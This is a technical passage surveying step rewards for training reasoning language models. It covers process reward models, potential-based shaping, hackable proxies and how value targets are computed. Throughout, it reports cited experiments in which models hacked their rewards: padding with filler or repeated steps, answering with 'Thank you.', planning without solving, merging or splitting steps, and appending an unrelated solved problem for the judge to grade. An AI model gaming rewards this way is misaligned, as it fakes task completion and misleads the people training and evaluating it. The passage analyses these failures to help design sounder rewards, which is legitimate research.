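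These fixes removed the harm but improved accuracy little. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both fixes changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points compared with the outcome reward alone. Gains were somewhat larger when the models sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one.

### Why penalties and averages failed

Gao and colleagues also checked two older remedies, without training a model on them. They padded a solution to a word problem in three ways: adding nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence, "The answer is: 110". They then compared each padded version's return with the original's. A remedy fails this test if padding raises the return.

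A length penalty, which subtracts an amount from each step's score, failed on all three kinds of padding. If the penalty is 0.1, a repeated step that scores 0.95 still adds 0.85 to the reward. A penalty large enough to cancel this gain would also cancel the gain from most real steps. The paper's formula multiplies the penalty by the step's position, so padding eventually stops adding reward, but with a penalty of 0.01, a step that scores 0.95 still adds reward at every position before the 95th.

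Length normalisation divides the total score by the number of steps, so the return cannot exceed the highest step score. This worked against nonsense steps and a repeated middle step, but failed when the final sentence was repeated enough times. An average rises whenever the model adds a step that scores above it. The six-step solution above averages 0.93, and adding 150 copies of its last step, each scoring 0.98, raises the average to 0.98.

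Standardising the scores has a similar weakness, because every above-average step keeps a positive reward. In training, this version worked for two epochs and then failed, as the table shows, so a shorter run would not have revealed the problem.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

The minimum rule from the first section comes from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*. Researchers who use process reward models to choose between finished solutions usually judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues brought this rule into training under the name PURE. If step $m$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

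$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le m \\ 0 & t > m. \end{cases}$$

In practice they used a smooth version that fits into ordinary training code. It multiplies each score by a weight,

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i ,$$

and then sums as usual. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. They set $T$ to 0.1.

One of the paper's training examples shows the difference between summing step rewards and using their minimum. The model wrote a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number, with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the calculation steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. With summed rewards, the returns from the planning steps are 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the return from every calculation step is negative.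 Leaving baselines aside, the update makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. A response that stopped after the plan would earn 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the full solution. With the minimum, the first seven steps each get −0.70 and the last two get 0, so the update doesn't reinforce any step of the wrong solution.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with both rules, using a scorer trained on human judgements of individual steps. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum and no outcome reward, the model reached 49.3%, slightly better than the 48.3% from outcome rewards alone. However, these two scores are from the best saved checkpoint. At step 270 the model trained only on step scores began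 to hack them too, with its step rewards rising as its accuracy dropped sharply.

### Planning without solving, and answering with "Thank you."

Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of hacking: responses that contain planning but no solving, responses written as one very long step, and responses with no real steps.

The summed rewards in the rotation example encourage a model to plan without solving. A printed response to a trigonometry problem has seven steps with headings, the last being "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but never computes anything. Each step is a sensible suggestion, so a scorer that checks for mistakes finds none.

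When the model trained only on step scores, the most common kind of response had no real steps. The model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, which doesn't show whether more steps will follow. It can rate "Thank you." highly because the phrase contains no error and would be harmless at the start of a longer response.

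Using the minimum step score as the reward encourages short responses, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Clipping has the same effect, because no step earns more than zero. The table below applies each rule to the six-step solution, two padded versions of it, and a response that says only "Thank you.", assuming the scorer gives that response 0.98. It leaves out the reward for the final answer.

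| Response | Sum | Average | Clipped at 0.9, then summed | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in six steps | 5.56 | 0.93 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus 150 filler steps at 0.13 | 25.06 | 0.16 | −115.60 | 0.13 |
| The same, plus 150 copies of the last step | 152.56 | 0.98 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| "Thank you." | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

Summing the step rewards is the only rule that rewards low-scoring filler, but every other rule scores "Thank you." higher than the correct solution. A real solution includes difficult steps, and the hardest one is likely to score lower than "Thank you."

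Outcome rewards remove the advantage of empty responses such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues gave reference answers to about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and added a point to the reward for a correct final answer on those. Training stayed about as stable as with outcome rewards on every problem. The small share is probably enough because the same policy answers all the problems and can't distinguish the ones with reference answers, so a habit of writing "Thank you." loses the extra point on about a tenth of them.

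The combination also gave the best benchmark average, 53.3%, but most of its 5-point lead over outcome rewards alone comes from one small test. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the combination scored 82.5% and outcome rewards alone scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. Their averages over the other four benchmarks differ by less than a point. On two other models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

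Outcome rewards did not prevent every collapse. In a run on a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards and kept the outcome rewards. For 360 training steps, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training continued normally. At step 361, the checker began marking some long, highly repetitive responses as correct. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed. Neither the checker nor the scorer penalised the repetition, because the checker tested only the final answer and the scorer's training data contained no such repetition.

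Cheng and colleagues then gave repetitive correct responses a reward of 0 instead of 1. This didn't help much because the model began repeating itself in near-synonyms that their repetition measure missed. Their explanation of the collapse is plausible, but it rests mainly on the order of events in a single run.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

The model also controls where its steps end. In PURE, a blank line ended each step, and the scorer rated the text between blank lines. By adding or omitting blank lines, the model could change how many scores it received and how much text each one covered.

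The giant steps came from this freedom and a badly chosen baseline. In one version of PURE, Cheng and colleagues took the average reward per step in the other responses and subtracted it from the reward for each step of a response. Suppose the other responses have six steps and earn 0.8 in total, or about 0.13 per step. If a new six-step response also earns 0.8, 0.13 is subtracted six times, which leaves an advantage of zero. Without blank lines, the same text counts as one step, so 0.13 is subtracted only once and the advantage is 0.67. The model learned to write everything as one very long step.

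A proper baseline doesn't depend on what the model does next, but here the total subtracted depended on how many blank lines the model then wrote. In the paper's example, the model calculates the median of a triangle without any blank lines and gets √545, when the answer is 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem with a per-token baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that the boundaries can move in either direction, depending on the formula. They trained a model to mark its steps with tags, and a second language model judged each step as correct or incorrect. One of their rewards combined the verdict on the whole solution, $y$, with the share of steps judged correct:

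$$r = 0.6\,y + 0.4\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

The policy began to split simple operations into many tiny steps. In a solution with three sound steps and one error, the share of sound steps is 0.75. If the policy splits the three sound steps into thirty, the share rises to 30/31, or 0.97, although the error is still there. Rewarding this share gave the lowest accuracy of the four formulas tested with this judge.

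Another formula led models to do the opposite and put the entire solution inside a single pair of tags. It gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, and then subtracted the average step reward from every step. The subtraction favoured single-step solutions because a six-step solution lost the average six times instead of once. Without it, six correct steps at one sixth each would add up to 1, the same as a single correct step. The subtraction has the same flaw as PURE's per-step baseline.

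### What carries over to hand-written rules

Both main experiments used step rewards from trained networks, so the results don't directly measure the effects of hand-written rules, and the 11.16% figure is not an estimate for rules based on line counts or keywords.

Accumulation does carry over, because it depends only on adding up the step rewards. The bonus of 0.1 points per line from the first section would give 15 points for 150 lines of filler. A hand-written rule may even be easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues' scorer gave the worst filler low marks, and a better scorer might have given it zero, but a line counter awards the full bonus for anything on a new line.

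Some direct evidence comes from rules that don't use a learned scorer. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to answer questions about charts. One reward gave a point for a response between 150 and 400 tokens long. Some models reached the minimum by writing strings of line breaks or repeating identical steps, which could cause a collapse from which training never recovered. The researchers changed the rule to give half a point starting at 100 tokens, so that the length could grow gradually, and nothing for a response with more than five line breaks in a row. They don't report how often the padding occurred. The models padded their responses even though the reward was capped at one point, so a cap doesn't stop a model from using padding to reach it.

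Measures of overlap with a reference can have the same weakness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, using a process reward for similarity to human critiques. At first the reward was recall, the share of points in the human critiques that the model's critiques covered. Extra critiques could never lower this share, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers replaced recall with an F1 score, which also penalizes unmatched critiques. In long runs the model then repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. A language model matched the critiques, so the reward was only partly a written formula.

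A model can also exploit how text is split into steps when a rule counts or averages pieces of text. Step Pruner's merged paragraphs, described in the previous section, are an example without a learned scorer, and they resemble PURE's giant steps. A rule that rewards the number of lines has the opposite effect and encourages extra line breaks.

A trained scorer's mistakes do not carry over to hand-designed rewards. High marks for "Understand pattern" or "Thank you." are errors a network makes on text unlike its training data, and further training can lead the policy to new errors that nobody anticipated. Rahman and colleagues report an extreme case. Before they restricted the format, their models appended an unrelated problem with a correct solution, and the judge graded that problem instead, a mistake a line counter can't make. The models received perfect scores while their test accuracy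 was close to zero.

Designers can work out a written rule's maximum in advance, so they can easily keep the most that step rewards can add below the value of a correct answer. If responses also can't lose points on their steps, no wrong response can score higher than a correct one. An uncapped bonus per line can't meet this condition, but the key-step bonus in R1-VL, which is at most 0.1 points, does when considered on its own. The condition doesn't affect how wrong responses compare with each other, however. When all the responses in a GRPO group are wrong, the bonus alone determines the update, as Step Pruner's penalty did among correct responses, so a model that can't yet solve a problem can still learn to pad its attempts until the bonus reaches its cap.

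## Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The agent that rode its bicycle in circles earned reward for heading towards the goal and lost nothing for heading away. An obvious repair is to charge as much for the way back as the way out earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a general version of this repair leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

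$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With this addition, the new reward has the same best policies as the original. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, the potential rises by 3 with each position nearer the goal. A forward move still earns the extra 3 points, but a backward move now loses an extra 3. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, the usual penalty for two moves, instead of gaining 1.

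Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score highest. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential-based shaping as the only additive change that leaves the best policies unchanged whatever the environment's dynamics (the rules that determine which state follows an action).

### Why the extra rewards cancel

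For a solution of finite length, the proof takes one line. A solution with $T$ steps runs from $s_1$, the problem alone, to $s_{T+1}$, the finished text. Its return with the added rewards is

$$G' = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G + \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign at the end of one step and a minus sign at the start of the next, so it cancels. The term $\Phi(s_1)$ is the same for every response to a problem. If the potential of every finished response is zero, all responses to that problem lose the same amount of total reward, and the ranking of all policies stays the same.

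The end term can make a worse ending score higher. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with a choice between two endings, one with a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first earns $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the first scores higher whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99 (about 0.1). A constant potential $c$ at every ending is harmless if $\gamma = 1$, as in the undiscounted returns of the first section. With a smaller $\gamma$, the leftover $\gamma^T c$ depends on length, so a positive constant favours short solutions and a negative one favours long solutions.

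The table below shows the exercise about three even numbers again, with a useless restatement of the problem added after the first line. The first rule is the bonus of 0.1 points per line. The second uses a potential of 0.1 for each line so far, and the third uses a potential of 0.3 for each intermediate result in the text (3n and n = 16). Both potentials drop to 0 when the solution ends, and $\gamma = 1$.

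| Line | Bonus per line | Line count as potential | Intermediate results as potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is 3n | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Restatement of the problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3n = 48, so n = 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The largest is 18 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

With 150 restatements, the plain bonus would total 15.3. Under the line-count potential, the first 152 lines would add 15.2 and the last line would subtract 15.2, so the filler would add nothing to the total reward.

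The first two rules differ only on the last line, and a similar point holds for any step reward for written text. Because text only grows, a model can reach a given partial solution in only one way, so a designer can define that solution's potential as the total step reward given so far. With $\gamma = 1$, every step reward is then a difference of potentials. But an ordinary bonus, unlike a potential-based reward, doesn't subtract the total at the end.

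The potential must be subtracted however a response ends. Grześ points out that any state where an episode stops counts as an ending, even if the cause is a time limit. The potential must therefore also be subtracted when a response reaches its token limit, or a model could keep its 15 points by never finishing.

This result weakens the claim that designing step rewards by hand is itself the danger. The number of lines is a poor measure of reasoning, and the number of times "therefore" appears may be a worse one, but either count leaves the best policy unchanged when used as a potential that is set to zero at the end. The designer's preference affects the best policy only if later step rewards don't cancel the reward for satisfying it.

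### What the guarantee costs

The same cancellation shows why safe shaping gives designers less than they might hope for. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, the return from step $t$ onwards is

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

This has the form of the estimated advantage, with the potential $\Phi$ as the baseline. When an update uses full returns, adding the shaping rewards therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\Phi$ as a baseline, and the update's average direction does not change.

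When training uses full returns, potential-based shaping also can't help a model learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Each step's return is then $-\Phi(s_t)$, which doesn't depend on the step the model chose, so the average update is still zero. In GRPO with one total reward per response, shaping has no effect even on a single batch, because every response in the group loses the same $\Phi(s_1)$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

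Shaping can make a difference when training relies on value estimates that are still inaccurate. In PPO, the shaped one-step surprise is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[V_\phi(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V_\phi(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big],$$

which is what PPO would calculate without shaping if its value estimates were higher by $\Phi$. The potential acts as a first guess at the value, and the value model then learns to correct it.

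*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved an exact version of this for Q-learning, an older method that keeps an estimated return, or Q-value, for each action in each state. One learner receives shaping rewards, and another receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state $s$. Given the same experiences, both learners make identical updates. If they choose actions by the differences between Q-values, as almost all methods do, they choose each action with the same probability.

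A good first guess can save a lot of learning time. Klassen notes that if $\Phi$ equals the value under the best policy, the best achievable return after shaping is zero from every state. A mistake then lowers the reward immediately. But Wiewiora warns that in tasks where an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low may make the learning time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also say that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

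For a reasoning model, that limit may not help much, because training stops long before it reaches the best policy. With the line-count potential, after 150 lines of filler, the next line's estimated advantage is −14 if the answer turns out correct and −15 if it doesn't. The subtraction of 15 averages out over many samples, but in a small batch the noise it adds can outweigh the one-point difference between a correct and an incorrect answer.

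Bootstrapping adds a different problem. At λ = 0.95, a prediction error 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so a distant deduction that offsets an earlier step reward has little effect on PPO's updates until the value model has learned to predict it. Until then, training can reinforce filler that gets an immediate reward of 0.1. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only which policy is best, not how training gets there.

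### Rewards that only resemble the safe form

The version of step rewards that Gao and colleagues call Delta also pays differences between adjacent scores, but in the opposite order. Let $u_k$ be the scorer's rating after step $k$ of a $K$-step solution. The last step earns no step reward, the one before it earns its full score, and every earlier step earns

$$r_k = u_k - u_{k+1}.$$

Adding these up from step $k$ gives

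$$(u_k - u_{k+1}) + (u_{k+1} - u_{k+2}) + \dots + (u_{K-2} - u_{K-1}) + u_{K-1} = u_k .$$

With weights $\alpha$ for the step scores and $w$ for a correct answer $R$, the return from any step $k$ before the last is therefore $\alpha u_k + wR$. Standard shaping would reward step $k$ with the difference $u_k - u_{k-1}$ and give a return of $wR - \alpha u_{k-1}$. Because $u_{k-1}$ depends only on the text before the step, subtracting it works as a baseline. Delta instead adds $u_k$, which depends on the step itself, so each step is effectively rewarded with its own score.

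No number of later steps can raise that return, so Delta stops a model from gaining reward by repeating steps. But Delta can still change which step is best. Suppose a difficult step scores 0.80 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 53%, while a vague remark scores 0.98 and leaves it at 50%. With Gao and colleagues' weights of 1 and 5, the difficult step has an expected return of 0.80 + 2.65 = 3.45 and the remark has 0.98 + 2.50 = 3.48. The outcome reward alone would favour the difficult step, and so would standard shaping.

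Delta's rewards from the start sum to $\alpha u_1 + wR$, so the first step's score should be the only step score that matters. But training credits each step only with rewards from that step onwards, which assumes that a step can't affect earlier rewards. Under Delta it can, because the reward for step $k-1$ includes $-u_k$. The update leaves this term out of step $k$'s credit, so it doesn't follow the gradient of Delta's total reward.

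Gao and colleagues claim only that Delta bounds the return. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim full invariance for a reward that doesn't have it. They trained a network, the Thinking Reward Model, to judge the quality of a whole piece of reasoning. If $q$ is its score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, a response earns

$$r = R\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q), \qquad \alpha = 0.2 .$$

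A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. Their theorem states that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies. The proof defines the potential of a partial solution as the model's score for it if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the differences and arrives at

$$\gamma^{T} \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}) \cdot \text{TRM}(\text{full response}),$$

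where TRM is the model's score. This is the end term that has to be zero, and here it is the entire bonus. Setting it to zero would remove the thinking reward altogether. The potential also depends on whether the answer will be correct, which the partial solution doesn't yet determine, so it isn't a function of the state as the theorem requires.

A weaker claim does hold. If a policy can answer every problem correctly, then any policy that is best under the new reward also does so. But the new reward is higher for correct solutions with higher scores, so the set of best policies shrinks. When no policy can reach perfect accuracy, a less accurate policy can rank above a more accurate one. A policy with 90% accuracy and an average score of 0.2 on its correct answers has an expected reward of 0.756, while one with 80% accuracy and a score of 0.9 has 0.784. The possible loss of accuracy is limited,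 because the less accurate policy can rank higher only if its accuracy is more than four-fifths of the other's.

The reward may still be useful. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks to 46.0%, from 44.0% with the outcome reward alone. It also gives wrong answers no reward, so a group of failed attempts can't teach the model to pad its text for a bonus. These advantages come from multiplying the score by correctness, not from potential-based shaping.

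Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model score an agent's progress towards a subgoal and use the score as a potential. They argue that even wildly wrong scores leave the best policy unchanged. Their proof assumes a process that never stops, so discounting eventually shrinks the end term (the discounted potential of the last state reached) to zero. Their numerical check, however, stops at a goal after two moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 1 everywhere, the end term is still 0.81, so the best return changes from 0.9 to 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71.

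It didn't change the best policy in any of their four tests, but it could. In their example, reaching the goal earns 1, and refusing to move earns −0.1 and sends the agent back to the start. If the goal has a potential of −2 and the other states have 0, finishing now earns 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, while going back and forth forever earns about −0.47, so the best policy never finishes. Setting the goal's potential to zero fixes this.

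The published algorithm also breaks the cancellation when the subgoal changes. A step that completes a subgoal may add a potential of 1 under the old subgoal, while the next step subtracts only 0.1 because the agent has barely started on the new one. The agent keeps the other 0.9, less any discount. Scoring the new state under the new subgoal in both steps would restore the cancellation.

Many designers don't attempt the potential-based form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write rewards for agents in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They note that a one-time bonus for a milestone, such as picking up the key, can't accumulate but can still change which course of action is best. In the even-numbers exercise, suppose a response earns 0.2 the first time it contains "3n = 48". If solutions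 with this equation succeed 60% of the time and solutions using another approach succeed 70% of the time, the first approach earns 0.8 on average and the second, better approach earns 0.7. Wang and colleagues consider a bonus repeated at every step a more direct problem, because it can favour longer attempts or delay the ending.

Rewards without this guarantee can still work very well. In one key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% of the time with rewards that the language model had revised after short trial runs. But in a lava-avoidance task, unrevised rewards reduced success from 64.4% to 38.2%, although results varied widely between runs.

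### When a proxy reward is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise any proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

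$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, and a change that improves the proxy return never reduces the true return. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give equal returns to policies whose true returns differ. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 point for each of three rooms it cleans, and it either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

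Such proxies become very rare once the set includes every stochastic policy, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because policies can be mixed. Suppose one policy has true and proxy returns of 1, another has 0 on both, and a third has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 0.8. Following the first policy 65% of the time and the second otherwise gives 0.65 on both, which is better than the third policy by the true reward but worse by the proxy.

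Potential-based shaping passes this strict test if the potential is zero at the end, because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. A small bonus usually fails. For example, the key-step bonus in R1-VL is at most 0.1 points, but it can still reverse the order of two policies. A policy with 50% accuracy that never matches the key steps gets an average reward of 0.50, while one with 45% accuracy that always matches them gets 0.55.

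The problem remains even if we consider only policies close to the best or only nearly deterministic ones. It disappears for a finite set of policies, where every true reward has at least one nontrivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so its possible policies form an infinite set, but that set leaves out some policies because no network can represent them all. For restricted infinite sets like this, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows such a proxy and one that doesn't.

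The theorem doesn't show that training on a hackable reward will lead to hacking. A reward counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this kind of reason. The definition also counts policies that do well on the true reward and badly on the proxy, though optimising the proxy is unlikely to produce such policies if they involve complex behaviour.

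The theorem also gives no reason to prefer rewards for final outcomes over rewards for hand-designed steps. If the true goal is sound reasoning, a reward for correct answers is hackable too, because a policy that often guesses correctly can earn more reward than one that reasons soundly but makes more arithmetic mistakes.

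## Value targets from final outcomes: how they are computed and what they measure

The case for value targets from final outcomes rests on the assumption that they measure only how often a partial solution leads to a correct outcome. Researchers compute these targets in several ways, and the assumption is more accurate for some methods than for others.

### Copying the final result to every prefix

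The cheapest method needs no sampling beyond the solutions themselves. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled complete solutions to each training problem and checked the final answers. They then labelled every prefix (the problem plus the steps up to some point) with the result of its own solution, 1 or 0. A network $f$ learned to predict these labels by minimising

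$$L = \sum_i \sum_t \big(f(s_{i,t}) - R_i\big)^2 ,$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the prefix of solution $i$ up to step $t$ and $R_i$ is that solution's result.

Suppose five solutions to the exercise about three even numbers share the same first line, and four of them reach 18. If the model predicts a value of $f$ for that line, its total squared error is $4(f-1)^2 + f^2$, which is smallest at $f = 0.8$, the share that succeeded. With enough samples, this share approaches the true chance of success. Yu and colleagues conclude that a network trained only on final results is a value model, even though nobody labelled any values. The standard PPO recipe trains its value model on the same targets.

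In practice, a prefix from the middle of a long solution usually appears only once, so its label is 1 or 0 even if its true value is 0.5. The network can only arrive at 0.5 by averaging the labels of prefixes that it represents as similar, and the outcomes don't determine which prefixes those are.

The labels still carry information about unfinished solutions. Yu and colleagues used their network to choose between candidate steps in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 11% to 78.7%.

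### Averaging rollouts

A more direct method measures each prefix separately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, gave every prefix to a second model, the completer, which finished the solution $N = 8$ times. They defined two labels from the results $R_1, \dots, R_N$:

$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j , \qquad \text{hard} = \max_j R_j .$$

The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them does.

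This takes a lot of computation, because a solution with 16 steps needs 128 rollouts. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses fewer rollouts by looking only for the first error. It samples eight rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. Finding the error among 16 steps takes four such halvings, or 32 rollouts. OmegaPRM also stores rollouts in a tree and reuses them. It produced 15 million labels with the same amount of computation that the original method used to produce 200,000.

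If a state's true chance of success is $p$, the soft label equals $p$ on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For eight rollouts:

| True chance of success | Standard error of the soft label | Chance that the hard label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 99.6% |
| 80% | 0.14 | over 99.99% |

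These errors are large compared with what a typical step contributes. In the even-numbers exercise, line 2 raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9. Eight rollouts from each state measure that gain of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.18. They rank the two states correctly 58% of the time, tie them 25% and reverse them 17%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 rollouts from each state. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a compromise that starts with 6 rollouts and adds more where the estimate is uncertain, up to 32.

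A network trained on many soft labels can average out much of this noise, because the errors fall equally above and below the true value. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a network may instead memorise the noise, and recommends treating each label as a count of $K$ successes in $N$ trials. If $N$ is the same for every label, a binomial likelihood gives the same training objective as the usual cross-entropy loss, up to constants. Using counts therefore helps only if the network also learns how uncertain its estimates are.

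The error in the hard label is systematic, so more data can't remove it. A state with a 10% success rate gets the label "correct" more often than not. On a multiple-choice question with four options, pure guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a nonsensical step would get that label 90% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models how often positive labels are unreliable in this way. As a simple case, suppose every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. If one of eight rollouts from a state succeeds, there is a 98% chance that the state's true success rate is below one half, but the state gets the same hard label as if all eight had succeeded.

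Extra rollouts make the hard label worse. The state with a 10% success rate is marked correct 34% of the time with 4 rollouts and 81% of the time with 16. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard label agreed with their labels on 86% of the steps at 4 rollouts and on fewer as the number of rollouts grew, while the soft label kept improving.

The hard label still estimates a value, but for a much stronger policy than the one that wrote the rollouts. The label's expected value, $1-(1-p)^8$, is exactly the chance of success for a policy that makes eight attempts and submits a correct one if it has one.

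### Search trees and bootstrapped targets

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, adapted the tree search of AlphaGo Zero to mathematics. A correct final answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so a success probability $p$ corresponds to a value of $2p - 1$. Each search follows a path of steps down the tree and scores the state it reaches. A finished solution gets its actual result, and an unfinished one gets the value network's current estimate. Each step on the path keeps the average of the scores $\hat V_j$ from the $n$ searches that passed through it,

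$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat{V}_j ,$$

and this average becomes the network's next training target. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of search and training on 15,000 questions with answers but no written solutions.

Suppose five searches pass through a step. Three finish, with two right answers (+1 each) and one wrong (−1), and two stop at unfinished solutions, which the untrained network scores at about 0. The average is 0.2, equivalent to a success rate of 60%. If the network had scored each unfinished solution at 0.9, the average would be 0.56, or 78%, with the same three results. The target therefore mixes real outcomes with the network's errors. The search also returns more often to steps that have scored well, so the average measures how the policy does when guided by the search, which is probably better than it would do alone.

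PPO can also train its value model on bootstrapped targets. For a state with $m$ tokens to go and no reward before the end, the target is

$$y_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\lambda^{k-1}\,V_\phi(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{m-1} R .$$

At λ = 1, the target is just the final result $R$. At λ = 0.95, a result 100 tokens away has almost no weight, and the target comes almost entirely from the network's value estimates for later states. Such targets vary less between samples, which can speed up learning. But they aren't computed only from the correctness of completed solutions, and a wrong estimate can spread from state to state until enough real results correct it.

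### A wrong step with a high value and a right step with a low one

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of success doesn't measure whether a step is correct. For example, a model asked how many real solutions $x^2 = 5x$ has might write, "Dividing by x gives x = 5, so there is one solution." This step is wrong because dividing by $x$ loses the solution $x = 0$. But if the model then tests $x = 0$ before answering and finds the second solution in seven of eight rollouts, the step gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1.

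The opposite happens with the question of how many three-digit numbers contain at least one 7. A model correctly writes that 100 of them have a 7 in the hundreds place, 90 in the tens place and 90 in the units place. If in nine attempts out of ten it then adds these figures and answers 280 instead of 252, because it counts numbers such as 177 twice, the value of the correct step is only 0.1. There is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts fail, and the hard label then marks a true statement as an error. OmegaPRM would then search for an error in the half of the solution that has none.

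Both numbers are correct as values, because this policy recovers from the first step and fails after the second. An update that discourages the second step would therefore improve the policy's accuracy for now. The numbers are wrong only as judgments of the reasoning. A value also remains well defined after a mistake, whereas *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) restricts its labels to the first error because the correctness of later steps may be ambiguous.

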